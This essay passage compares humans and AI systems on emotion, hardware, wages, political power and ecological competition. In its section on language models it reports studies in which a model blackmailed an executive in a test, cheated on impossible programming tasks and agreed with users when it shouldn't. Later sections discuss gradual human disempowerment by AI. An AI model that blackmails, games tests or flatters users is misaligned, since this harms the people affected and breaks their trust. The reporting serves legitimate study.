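But Shiv and colleagues had designed a game that rewarded taking risks, and they told the players the odds. The researchers point out that the patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain had done badly in an earlier test that hid the odds. Shiv also told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that people with this kind of brain damage typically lose their jobs and friends.

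### The Iowa Gambling Task

The test with hidden odds was the Iowa Gambling Task, which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues developed in the 1990s. Players turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, and have to discover for themselves how the decks differ. Each card from two of the decks wins $100, but some also carry penalties, which add up to $1,250 for every ten cards. Each card from the other two decks wins only $50, with penalties of $250 for every ten cards. Overall, the $100 decks lose $250 per ten cards, while the $50 decks gain $250.

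Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks. They also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, which the researchers detected by measuring how well their skin conducted electricity. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, showed no such response and kept returning to the bad decks, some even after working out which decks were bad.

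Damasio explained these results with the somatic marker hypothesis. He proposed that experience attaches bodily feelings to possible actions, so that a bad option feels wrong before a person has finished thinking about it. In a 1997 paper, he and his colleagues reported that healthy players made good choices before they knew why.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they said. The original researchers had asked only open questions, such as what players knew about the game. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. Nearly all the students who were choosing well could name a good deck and give figures that justified the choice.

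They had another explanation for the patients' failure. The bad decks start well, and one of them pays out nine times before its first loss, of $1,250. The patients may have found it hard to stop choosing decks that had been paying. When other researchers reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory concerns emotional signals, conscious or not. They argued that breaking a habit itself requires an emotional signal to stop, and that their critics had not explained why patients who understood the game still played badly. But a later experiment supported the critics on timing. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, found that players' choices improved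 after they gained knowledge of the decks, not after their skin responses began to distinguish good decks from bad.

Maia and McClelland acknowledged that they had not disproved the hypothesis. The evidence that bodily feelings guide people before they know anything is weak, but it remains plausible that emotion helps people act on what they know. This does not show that a machine needs emotions, since a short program could play the Iowa game well by recording the average result from each deck. The patients are also poor models of an emotionless machine, because an injury to a brain that normally relies on feeling may do more than remove the feeling.

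### How anger can pay

An emotion that makes people act against their own interests can still benefit them if others expect it. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 with a responder, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will accept $1, since that is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this will offer $1. But if the proposer knows that the responder would angrily reject anything below $4, he will offer $4, and she gets four times as much without ever getting angry.

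Often the proposer won't know which kind of responder she faces. Let q be the probability that the responder is the angry kind. Offering $1 leaves the proposer with $9 if the responder accepts, so it is worth 9(1 − q) on average, while offering $4 leaves her with a certain $6. The larger offer is better when

6 > 9(1 − q), so q > 1/3

If more than a third of responders have a temper, a proposer earns more by offering everyone $4 than by offering $1, so the calm ones get $4 too. An unemotional machine could also get $4, as long as proposers couldn't tell it apart from an angry person. A proposer who recognised it would offer it $1.

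The economist Thomas Schelling showed in the 1950s that bargainers can gain by giving up their freedom to back down. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Robert Frank argued that emotions bind people in a similar way. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt stops people from cheating when they would benefit from it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off.

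Loyalty can work the same way. Prospect magazine retells Schelling's story of a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but only if she won't testify against him. She would gladly promise, but once free she would have no selfish reason to keep her word. If the kidnapper could see that guilt would make her keep it, he could safely let her go, so she would be in less danger than a purely calculating victim.

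In *Emotions as strategic signals*, Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel argue that Frank's theory depends on the philosopher David Gauthier's discredited idea that a rational person will keep agreements even when she would gain by breaking them. A common objection to that idea is that someone who would feel guilty about cheating doesn't really gain by it, so she faces a different choice from the one in the theory. This is a problem for Frank's account of rationality, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of the ultimatum game. *Credible Threats* (2025) instead uses anger and frustration to explain the power to commit that Schelling had taken for granted.

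Anger can also lose people money. If the proposer doesn't expect it and offers $1, a responder who angrily rejects the offer loses the dollar. Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, had patients respond to 22 proposers, each dividing $10. Patients with ventromedial damage rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than other people, and so gave up more money. The researchers suggest that these patients could not regulate their emotions properly. Damage to much the same part of the brain therefore seems to have made people bolder investors and angrier bargainers, which does not fit well with the idea that losing normal emotion makes people rational.

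Machines may not need anger to make commitments. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a game played only once, where each would otherwise gain by cheating. Similarly, a program can commit to rejecting every offer below $4 without anger if the other side can see its code. But this works only if the other side can check which program is running and trust the owner not to replace it. This check is much harder with a language model, because even its developers can't tell from its weights exactly what it will do.

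### Whether language models are calm and rational

Current AI systems are also less like unemotional calculators than is popularly claimed. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers took 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt each one. By comparing the model's internal activity across these stories, they found a pattern, called a vector, for each emotion. They could then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model worked, a technique called steering.

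The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, they changed when the researchers raised the dose of a painkiller that a user claimed to have taken and kept the rest of the message almost the same. The vectors also affected what the model did. In a version of the blackmail test described earlier, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs without steering. This rose to 72 per cent when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, and fell to zero when they strengthened "calm". On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, raising the "desperate" vector from weak to strong increased the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 per cent. In one example, the model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate.

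In these tests, no single emotional setting was best for every task. Strong anger led the model to tell the whole company about the executive's affair instead of using it for blackmail, so it lost its leverage. Reducing nervousness made blackmail more common, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. More calm was not always better, since it made the model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't.

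The "desperate" vector also became more active without artificial steering, as the model repeatedly failed a programming test. Sofroniew and colleagues call such effects "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people influenced by an emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting internal state that acted as a mood, although the model can draw on earlier parts of a conversation.

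In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think that even the term "functional emotions" overstates what language models have. When people are afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their bodies prepare to act. A language model, however, goes through the same fixed sequence of calculations whether or not its "afraid" vector is active. Brain scans of people also show no consistent pattern for each emotion, so Goldenberg and Gross think a consistent vector is more likely to be a learned concept of fear than fear itself.

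According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. The paper argues that internal patterns would be better evidence of the model's own emotions if they tracked what had happened to the system and human writing could not fully explain them.

These objections are strong reasons to doubt that language models have feelings, but they matter less in a contest between machines and people, because the harm is the same whatever the cause, as with role-played blackmail. Engineers can measure and adjust these patterns far more precisely than people can adjust their own moods, which gives machines one advantage.

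Language models also make choices that seem irrational. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several of them with people on moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing, and most of them tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

In another 2025 study, Seungpil Lee and colleagues at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea let language models play a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time. Each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, so the best strategy was not to play. Some models kept betting until they went bankrupt, and did so more often when they could choose how much to bet. Both studies used models that are now out of date, and developers may have reduced these biases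 since. But models learn from human writing and human ratings, so there is no reason to expect them to be free of human failings merely because they are machines.

### Brains and data centres

The comparison of bodies with hardware gives machines clearer advantages.

| | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce another adult or copy | About 20 years | Minutes, given a spare computer |
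| Working hours per week | About 40 | Up to 168 |
| Power | About 20 watts for the brain, 100 for the whole body | Up to 1.2 gigawatts for a very large data centre |
| Lifespan | About 73 years | Roughly five years for a server; no fixed limit for a model's weights |

A model can be copied far faster than people can pass on information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A link that carries 100 billion bits a second can copy it in under three minutes. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behaviour, including speech and typing, conveys about 10 bits of information a second. At that rate, passing on two terabytes would take about 50,000 years.

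Memory is a less complete advantage for machines. Computers can store files exactly for as long as someone maintains them, and a model's weights can outlast every machine that has run them. But companies usually fix the weights before releasing a model, so until the company trains it again, it has to rely on notes or saved conversations to retain anything new. A child who touches a hot stove, by contrast, learns from it immediately. Models also reproduce some of their training material incorrectly and sometimes invent sources that don't exist.

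Whether AI or the human brain uses less energy depends on what we compare. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, enough to power 60 million brains, but it is meant to serve a vast number of users at once. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 43 seconds. If a person took ten minutes to write the same answer, their brain would use about 14 times as much energy. But Google's figure leaves out training, and an AI agent that works for hours uses far more energy than a single reply does.

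Training a large language model uses much more energy than a human brain does while growing up. Researchers led by David Patterson estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. A brain running on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. But all copies of a model share one training run, while each person has to grow up separately. With about 370 copies of GPT-3 in use, the training energy per copy would fall to that of a single brain. Newer models need much more training, so they would need more copies to match the brain.

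### What bodies can do without factories

Living bodies have the advantage in repair and growth. Heylighen calls their constant rebuilding autopoiesis, or self-production. The human body replaces about 330 billion cells a day, mostly blood cells and cells lining the gut. It makes the new cells from food, water and air. Six elements make up about 99 per cent of the body's mass.

Some feelings exist to protect this process. Heylighen gives the example of an animal that spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter. The taste quickly stops a mistake that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. Pain similarly makes people rest an injured leg while it heals. A body without such feelings would be worse at staying alive. The rare people born unable to feel pain, for example, injure themselves without noticing.

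Computers depend on people for this kind of care. Meta reported in 2024 that 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips were unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software handled most of the interruptions, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. A data centre can therefore recover from many failures on its own, but it can't make its own replacement chips.

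Making that chip takes months and requires extremely pure silicon, hundreds of processing steps and a factory that may cost more than $20 billion. Such a factory is also easy to shut down. In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid, and the local utility cut power to Samsung's chip factory in Austin, which took more than a month to return to normal production. The same storm left millions of people without power and killed more than 200, but most people survived with blankets, stored food and help from their neighbours.

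Modern humans depend on industry more than this comparison suggests. Cities need electricity to pump water and keep food cold, and about half the world's people eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser. If power grids failed everywhere for years, a very large number of people would die. But humanity lived without electricity for nearly all of its history, and some communities could do so again. Today's AI systems would stop within days, when their backup generators ran out of fuel.

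### How the environment decides

In a working industrial economy, machines have an established advantage over people in how easily they can be copied, how long they can work and how fast they share information. Emotions, however, help in some situations and hurt in others. Fear is a disadvantage in a long series of favourable bets with known odds, while a reputation for anger or loyalty is useful in bargaining with people who can recognise it. Whether a body is a handicap depends even more on the surroundings.

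Machines are much better suited to space than people are. The Voyager 1 probe, which runs on plutonium power and has no crew to feed, left Earth in 1977 and was still sending back data in 2025. No human could have survived the journey. This supports Moravec's expectation that machines would do better than people beyond Earth, although engineers have had to send the probe new instructions to keep it working.

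A severe solar storm would disrupt machines more than human bodies. In March 1989, one brought down Quebec's power grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without electricity for around nine hours. The storm did not directly harm their bodies, but any computer without backup power stopped. A much larger storm could destroy transformers that take many months to replace. The advantage of machine hardware would be permanent only if machines could rebuild the power stations and chip factories themselves after such a disaster.

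## Whether people could still earn a living beside better workers

Machines that are cheap to copy and can work around the clock might one day do every job better than people, but employers could still have reason to hire people. The argument comes from the British economist David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently than the other.

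Suppose a person can produce either 1 unit of software or 2 units of care in an hour, while a machine can produce either 100 units of software or 20 of care. The machine is a hundred times better at software but only ten times better at care. It gives up 5 units of software for each unit of care it provides, while the person gives up only half a unit. She therefore has a comparative advantage in care, meaning that she gives up less of other goods to provide it.

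If a worker moves from software to care for an hour, she makes 1 less unit of software and 2 more units of care. The machine can then spend six minutes less on care and use that time to make 10 more units of software. People get as much care as before and 9 more units of software, so it makes sense to employ her even though the machine is better at both jobs.

### The ceiling on her wage

The same figures limit what she can earn. The machine could provide her 2 units of care in a tenth of an hour, so nobody has a reason to pay her more than a tenth of the price of a machine hour. That is $10 if machine time costs $100 an hour, and 50 cents if it costs $5.

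| Price of a machine hour | Highest hourly wage | What an hour's wage buys | Work needed to pay $1,000 in rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | 10 units of software or 2 of care | 100 hours |
| $5 | $0.50 | 10 units of software or 2 of care | 2,000 hours |

The table is based on the assumption that competition pushes the prices of software and care down to the cost of the machine time needed to produce them. Cheaper machines lower those prices by the same proportion as her wage, so she can buy as much software and care as before. But machines can't make more land, and if her rent stays at $1,000 a month, she can't pay it on 50 cents an hour. Even if she worked all of the roughly 730 hours in a month, she would earn only about $365.

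Comparative advantage therefore gives her something useful to do but does not guarantee her a living. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the theory does not predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. Those depend on what remains scarce once machines are plentiful, and economists make different assumptions about what that will be.

### If computing power stays scarce

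The economics blogger Noah Smith makes the best-known optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that people could still have well-paid work because AI needs computing power and they don't. In his example, a unit of computing can do $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of engineering, while a human doctor produces only $200 worth of medical work in the same time. Employing the doctor still pays, because using the computing for medicine would mean giving up the more valuable engineering.

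This works only while computing remains expensive. If a unit cost $500 instead of $2,000, the AI could do the doctor's $200 worth of work for $100, so she could charge no more than that. Smith replies that abundant AI would make society richer, which would increase demand for AI and so keep raising the value of its best uses. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a rebuttal of his post, argues that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI becomes strong enough.

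In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) makes a similar assumption about scarcity but doesn't find that the value of computing keeps rising. He imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing. In his main model, only computing and human skill are scarce, and the supply of computing grows without limit.

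He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy must keep expanding in order to grow, from supplementary work, which it need not expand. Energy production is a likely bottleneck, while live performance may be supplementary. If care were a bottleneck and only people provided it, the supply of care would stay fixed while machines made more and more software. Care would become so valuable that machines would start to provide it too. The most a person could then earn would be the cost of the computing needed to replace her:

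wage = A × C

In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage is A times C, where C is the amount of computing that would replace her in the work that is hardest for machines, and A is the value of what one unit of computing produces. A settles at a fixed level, so wages stop growing while the economy expands with the supply of computing. People in supplementary jobs earn less than this formula gives, which is why no one automates their work.

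In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing grows. He cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. On those figures, the computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If computing grew to 10³⁰ operations a second, eight billion people would supply less than 1 per cent of the total, even on the higher estimate for a brain, and earn less than 1 per cent of income.

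Even so, he finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much as a group. Some workers could still lose heavily, especially if machines suddenly learned to do the only work they were trained for. The argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for those resources.

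### If only human tasks, or only land, stay scarce

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank all human tasks by complexity and assume that machines can handle more complex ones each year. In their model, the economy needs every task, so the remaining human tasks become more valuable as machines make everything else plentiful. But automation also pushes workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their wages. Wages therefore depend on whether investment in new capital keeps up with automation.

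If there is no upper limit to the complexity of human tasks, and enough difficult ones remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, wages collapse when machines reach it. This happens after 20 years in one simulation and after five in another. Wages can also collapse earlier and then recover, if machines rapidly take over office work and investment catches up later.

Korinek and Suh also show that societies could create scarcity deliberately by reserving some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, even if machines could do them. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing after full automation became possible. Slowing automation could also raise wages, but society would give up a growing share of output.

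Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, is more pessimistic because he assumes that natural resources will be scarce. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard equation for an economy's output, Y:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Nᶜ

L is labour, including AI workers, K is capital such as factories and roads, N is land, and A here is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c measure how much labour, capital and land contribute to output, and they add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and AI increases labour and capital a thousandfold while land stays fixed. Output then grows about 500-fold and wages fall by half. Doubling A would cancel that fall, so even a huge AI workforce need not make people poor while technology is improving quickly.

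Barnett expects innovation to support wages for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slowed, adding more AI workers would push wages down. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people died and labour became scarcer. AI workers that needed less energy than a human body would remove that floor.

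He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He did not derive these estimates from the equation. The equation is better evidence for the long-run danger than for any date, because the date depends on how fast AI, capital and technology grow.

### What happened to working horses

According to *You are not a horse*, the number of horses in America rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, even as railways spread across the country. Then cars, lorries and tractors replaced them, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms.

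Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they also used a lot of land. *Reshaping the Landscape* estimates that between 1880 and 1920 working animals ate the crops from more than a quarter of America's harvested cropland. The area used to feed horses and mules peaked in 1915 at about 93 million acres. Once a tractor could do the work, a farmer could use that land to grow food for sale. Smith thinks feed mattered less than stable space in cities and the human labor of caring for the animals. Either way, it made sense to replace a horse when its upkeep cost more than its work was worth.

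The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1966 that human workers might become obsolete, as horses had. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that his warning seemed to be coming true in 1982, when US unemployment passed 10 per cent after rising from one business cycle to the next. That long rise then ended. Leontief's forecast has not come true so far, but no machine of his time could do every kind of human work.

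Horses also lacked several protections that people have. They could not own anything, so whatever they earned went to their owners, who decided how many to breed and when to slaughter them. People can earn income from machines they own, vote for governments that tax machines, and pass laws that reserve land or energy for human use. In a 2026 repost of his essay, Smith says AI's real economic danger is that it could use up the land and energy people need. He recommends laws limiting how much of both data centres can take.

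With this kind of protection, living standards could rise while wages collapsed. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to become much better off through income from investments and other sources. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company they founded to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. The poorer half of American households own only about 1 per cent of household-owned shares. Most people would therefore depend on governments to share the proceeds of automation, and would need enough political power to make them do it.

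### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose political power along with their wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. If AI did these things instead, humans could slowly lose control of society without any system seeking power or any sudden rebellion. The paper says this could plausibly end in human extinction.

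In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour. Businesses make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI replaced most workers, a growing share of spending could go to AI operations, such as more data centres. People might still be rich by today's standards but have less and less influence over what the economy produced. In a worse case, AI systems could bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

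Governments also need citizens to pay income tax and serve as soldiers and officials, and they rely on most people to obey the law voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these needs encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. They compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and has less reason to listen to taxpayers. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

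Norway shows that a democracy can survive oil wealth. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government still taxes workers and needs them to run the country. It is therefore only a partial test of what would happen if citizens had no economic value to the state.

Culture has a weaker connection to wages. Until now, an idea that destroyed every community that adopted it would have died out with its believers. AI systems that write and read most of the world's text could keep such an idea in circulation. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, and some of these probably entered the training data of later models. People found that models from other companies could easily imitate Sydney. It did little harm, but it spread in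 a way that no earlier fictional character had.

Losses in one area could make it harder to resist losses in another. For example, a government could solve the immediate problem of poverty by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence humans still have, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening human control. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

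### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that humans are unlikely to lose their economic power as a group. Even if wages disappeared, humans would still own capital and could have AI systems invest it for them, and governments could tax what those systems earned. If the systems did what their owners wanted, a few people would probably gain enormous power while everyone else lost theirs. The post's guess is that well-behaved AI disempowering all humans is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

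This would be little comfort to anyone outside the small group of owners. But it matters for the claim that machines will outcompete humanity, because people who used machines to dominate others would still control the machines.

Owners could also lose control while keeping their legal rights. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of His Majesty, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Shareholders might similarly still own an AI-run company that they no longer understood or directed. The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost their power partly by force. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him in 1649. Powerful people today might also notice that they were losing control and fight to keep it.

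Their success would depend partly on whether they could cooperate. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of its authors wrote that the main uncertainty was whether groups find it easier or harder to solve shared problems as all their members become smarter. If several states in an arms race had superb AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. They might instead invent better ways to make threats, or warn their governments that a settlement would eventually leave them powerless.

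Ordinary people might resist too. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating society as largely passive and for including feedback that worsens disempowerment but not feedback that slows it. He expects conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who lose their jobs or autonomy to it. He also expects countries to diverge, for instance because the European Union has stronger traditions of regulation and social security than the United States.

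His historical examples show that people are likely to resist, but not that resistance works. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop mechanisation. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI, but studios still needed writers. A strike has little force against an employer who can manage without the strikers. This is a reason to act early, while people's labour still gives them bargaining power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests dealing with the problems as they emerge, when people will understand them better. That could work for problems governments can reverse, but waiting would be risky if people lost the means to insist on a change in the meantime.

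### What has happened to jobs so far

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*. His forecast is not evidence that those jobs were disappearing.

Some of the best evidence comes from American payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the employment gap between young workers in the most exposed jobs and their peers was 19 per cent, but they did not find a similar loss across the whole workforce.

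It is hard to tell how much of the gap AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI. The Stanford researchers tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firms. A 2025 Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. Both findings could be correct, since firms may stop recruiting beginners before they cut the pay or hours of existing staff.

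AI can also help beginners do a job while reducing the number of beginners that firms need. When a company gave more than 5,000 customer support agents an AI assistant, they resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced improved most. The company could then handle the same number of problems with about 13 per cent fewer hours of work. But if cheaper support led customers to use it more, the company might need as many agents as before.

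None of this is much help in predicting wages after full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising until machines have taken over most tasks, and then collapse, so strong employment today doesn't rule out a later collapse. Wages in the model can also fall and then recover if enough difficult human tasks remain, so the losses among young workers need not be the start of a permanent decline.

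## Whether humans and machines could coexist

People who earned no wages could still live beside machines on income from property or tax-funded payments, as long as enough food, land and energy remained for them to buy. Ecologists have studied a similar problem in other species for about a century.

In the early 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two single-celled organisms, *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*, both separately and together, with a steady supply of food. Each thrived on its own. When they shared a tube, *P. caudatum* was more numerous at first, but *P. aurelia* eventually drove it to extinction. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. If the same resource limits two species, they cannot coexist stably, because even a slight advantage adds up until only one species is left. The American ecologist David Tilman later worked out that the winner should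 be the species that can maintain its numbers on the smallest supply of the resource, which need not be the stronger or more intelligent one.

Gause also found that *P. bursaria* and *P. caudatum* could both survive in the same tube, where *P. bursaria* ate yeast near the bottom and *P. caudatum* ate bacteria higher up. In the open sea, dozens of plankton species live in the same water on the same few nutrients, and ecologists still disagree about why so few of them die out. Competitive exclusion is a reliable prediction only when conditions stay constant and the competitors need the same thing.

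### A model with people and machines

In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed equations that ecologists still use to describe competition. For people and machines, they are

dH/dt = r₁H(1 − (H + aM)/K₁)

dM/dt = r₂M(1 − (M + bH)/K₂)

H is the number of people and M the number of machines. The left-hand sides are the rates at which these numbers change, and r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates when there is plenty of room. K₁, the carrying capacity for people, is the number of people the environment could support without any machines, and K₂ is the number of machines it could support without any people. Each machine uses a fraction a of what one person needs, and each person uses as much as b machines.

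Suppose the environment could support 100 people, each machine uses 5 per cent of what a person needs, and each person takes up the room of one machine. If there is room for 1,000 machines, the numbers settle at about 53 people and 947 machines. If there is room for 10,000, the machines multiply until nothing is left for people, who die out. The threshold is room for 2,000 machines, which together would use everything that 100 people need. This could happen even if the machines were neither hostile nor cleverer than people.

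The outcome with 1,000 machines depends on something other than human consumption, such as a shortage of chips, keeping the number of machines down. If both groups lived on the same electricity and needed nothing else, one person would use as much as 20 machines, so b would be 20 instead of 1. No mixture would then be stable. With room for 1,000 machines, people would multiply until the machines had nothing left, and with room for 10,000 the machines would do this to people. Stable coexistence requires both

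aK₂ < K₁ and bK₁ < K₂

which means that each group runs out of room for itself before it can crowd out the other.

The model treats carrying capacities as fixed, but machines might raise the human limit by growing food or generating power. If each machine met its own needs and 2 per cent of a person's, *a* would be negative, and 1,000 machines would raise the limit from 100 people to about 120. People in the model multiply until they run out of resources, but birth rates in most rich countries are too low to maintain the population. The model also has no property or laws, so it cannot represent a society that reserves land for people.

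### Which resources they share

People need food, fresh water and breathable air, while machines need chips and electricity. These needs overlap mainly through land and energy. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm in a sunny place produces very roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so 0.2 hectares could supply 20 kilowatts. That would run 20 AI chips that each draw a kilowatt, cooling included. By this rough estimate, powering one chip takes an area equal to 5 per cent of one person's share of cropland.

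But solar panels also work in deserts, where crops don't grow, so machines could expand a long way without taking farmland, much as *P. bursaria* fed where its competitor didn't. Competition for energy is still mild globally. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. In Ireland, where technology companies have built many data centres, they use more than a fifth, so serious local shortages could occur long before a global one.

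Machines on Earth would share the atmosphere with people, and all the energy they use ends up as heat. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, and growth of 3 per cent a year would multiply that by 60 in about 140 years. At that level, the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as all the carbon dioxide people have added so far, unless the energy came from sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Machines tolerate heat better than crops do, so they could make the planet much worse for people even without taking their food.

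### Why selection might favour machines that help people

In the Lotka-Volterra equations, each machine always has the same effect on people. Lo and Zhao built a model in which that effect can evolve. They divide AI systems into units, each with enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. In each generation, which is one round of training and deployment, a unit acts as either self-directed or aligned. A self-directed unit spends everything it earns on making more copies, while an aligned unit spends part of its earnings on a service to humans, such as public health work. Each lineage passes on the share of its units that act as aligned.

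When machines help people, people become healthier and more numerous, which may benefit machines in general. But every lineage of machines gets this benefit, including those that do nothing for people. Only the helpful lineages use resources to provide it, so selection would eliminate helping if no other factors were involved.

Lo and Zhao's answer depends on failures that affect many machines at once. Machines in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a software flaw or power shortage can stop all of them. People then decide which ones to restore. If people mostly restore the aligned ones, helping people puts a lineage at a slight disadvantage in normal times but helps it recover from a disaster.

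Suppose a failure occurs in one generation out of 20, and helping reduces a unit's copies by 10 per cent in normal generations. Suppose also that machines cannot restore themselves and people restore only aligned units. The table compares lineages after 19 normal generations and one failure.

| Aligned share of the lineage | Share that survives the failure | Final size (largest = 100) |
|---|---|---|
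| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 82 |
| 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 75% | 75% | 90 |
| 100% | 100% | 72 |

The fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the failure destroys it, while the fully aligned one survives intact but gives up more growth than that protection is worth. The half-aligned lineage does best in the long run, even if none of its units understands this or cares about people.

When people offer no reward except restoration, the share that selection favours is

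f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

If the formula gives a number below 0, f is 0, and if it gives a number above 1, f is 1. The chance of a failure in each generation is p, and the cost of helping is c. People restore an aligned unit with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. The machines' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of people's ability to restore them, is h. The table assumes perfect targeting (s = 1) and complete dependence (h = 0), so f is 0.05/0.10, or one half.

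### Two thresholds for alignment

If people target their help too inaccurately, self-directed machines get nearly as much of it as aligned ones, and selection favours machines with no alignment. In the example, people need an accuracy of about 74 per cent to prevent this. More reliable machines would gain less from human help as insurance against failures, so selection for helpfulness would be weaker. If failures happened in one generation in 50 instead of one in 20, people would need an accuracy of about 86 per cent.

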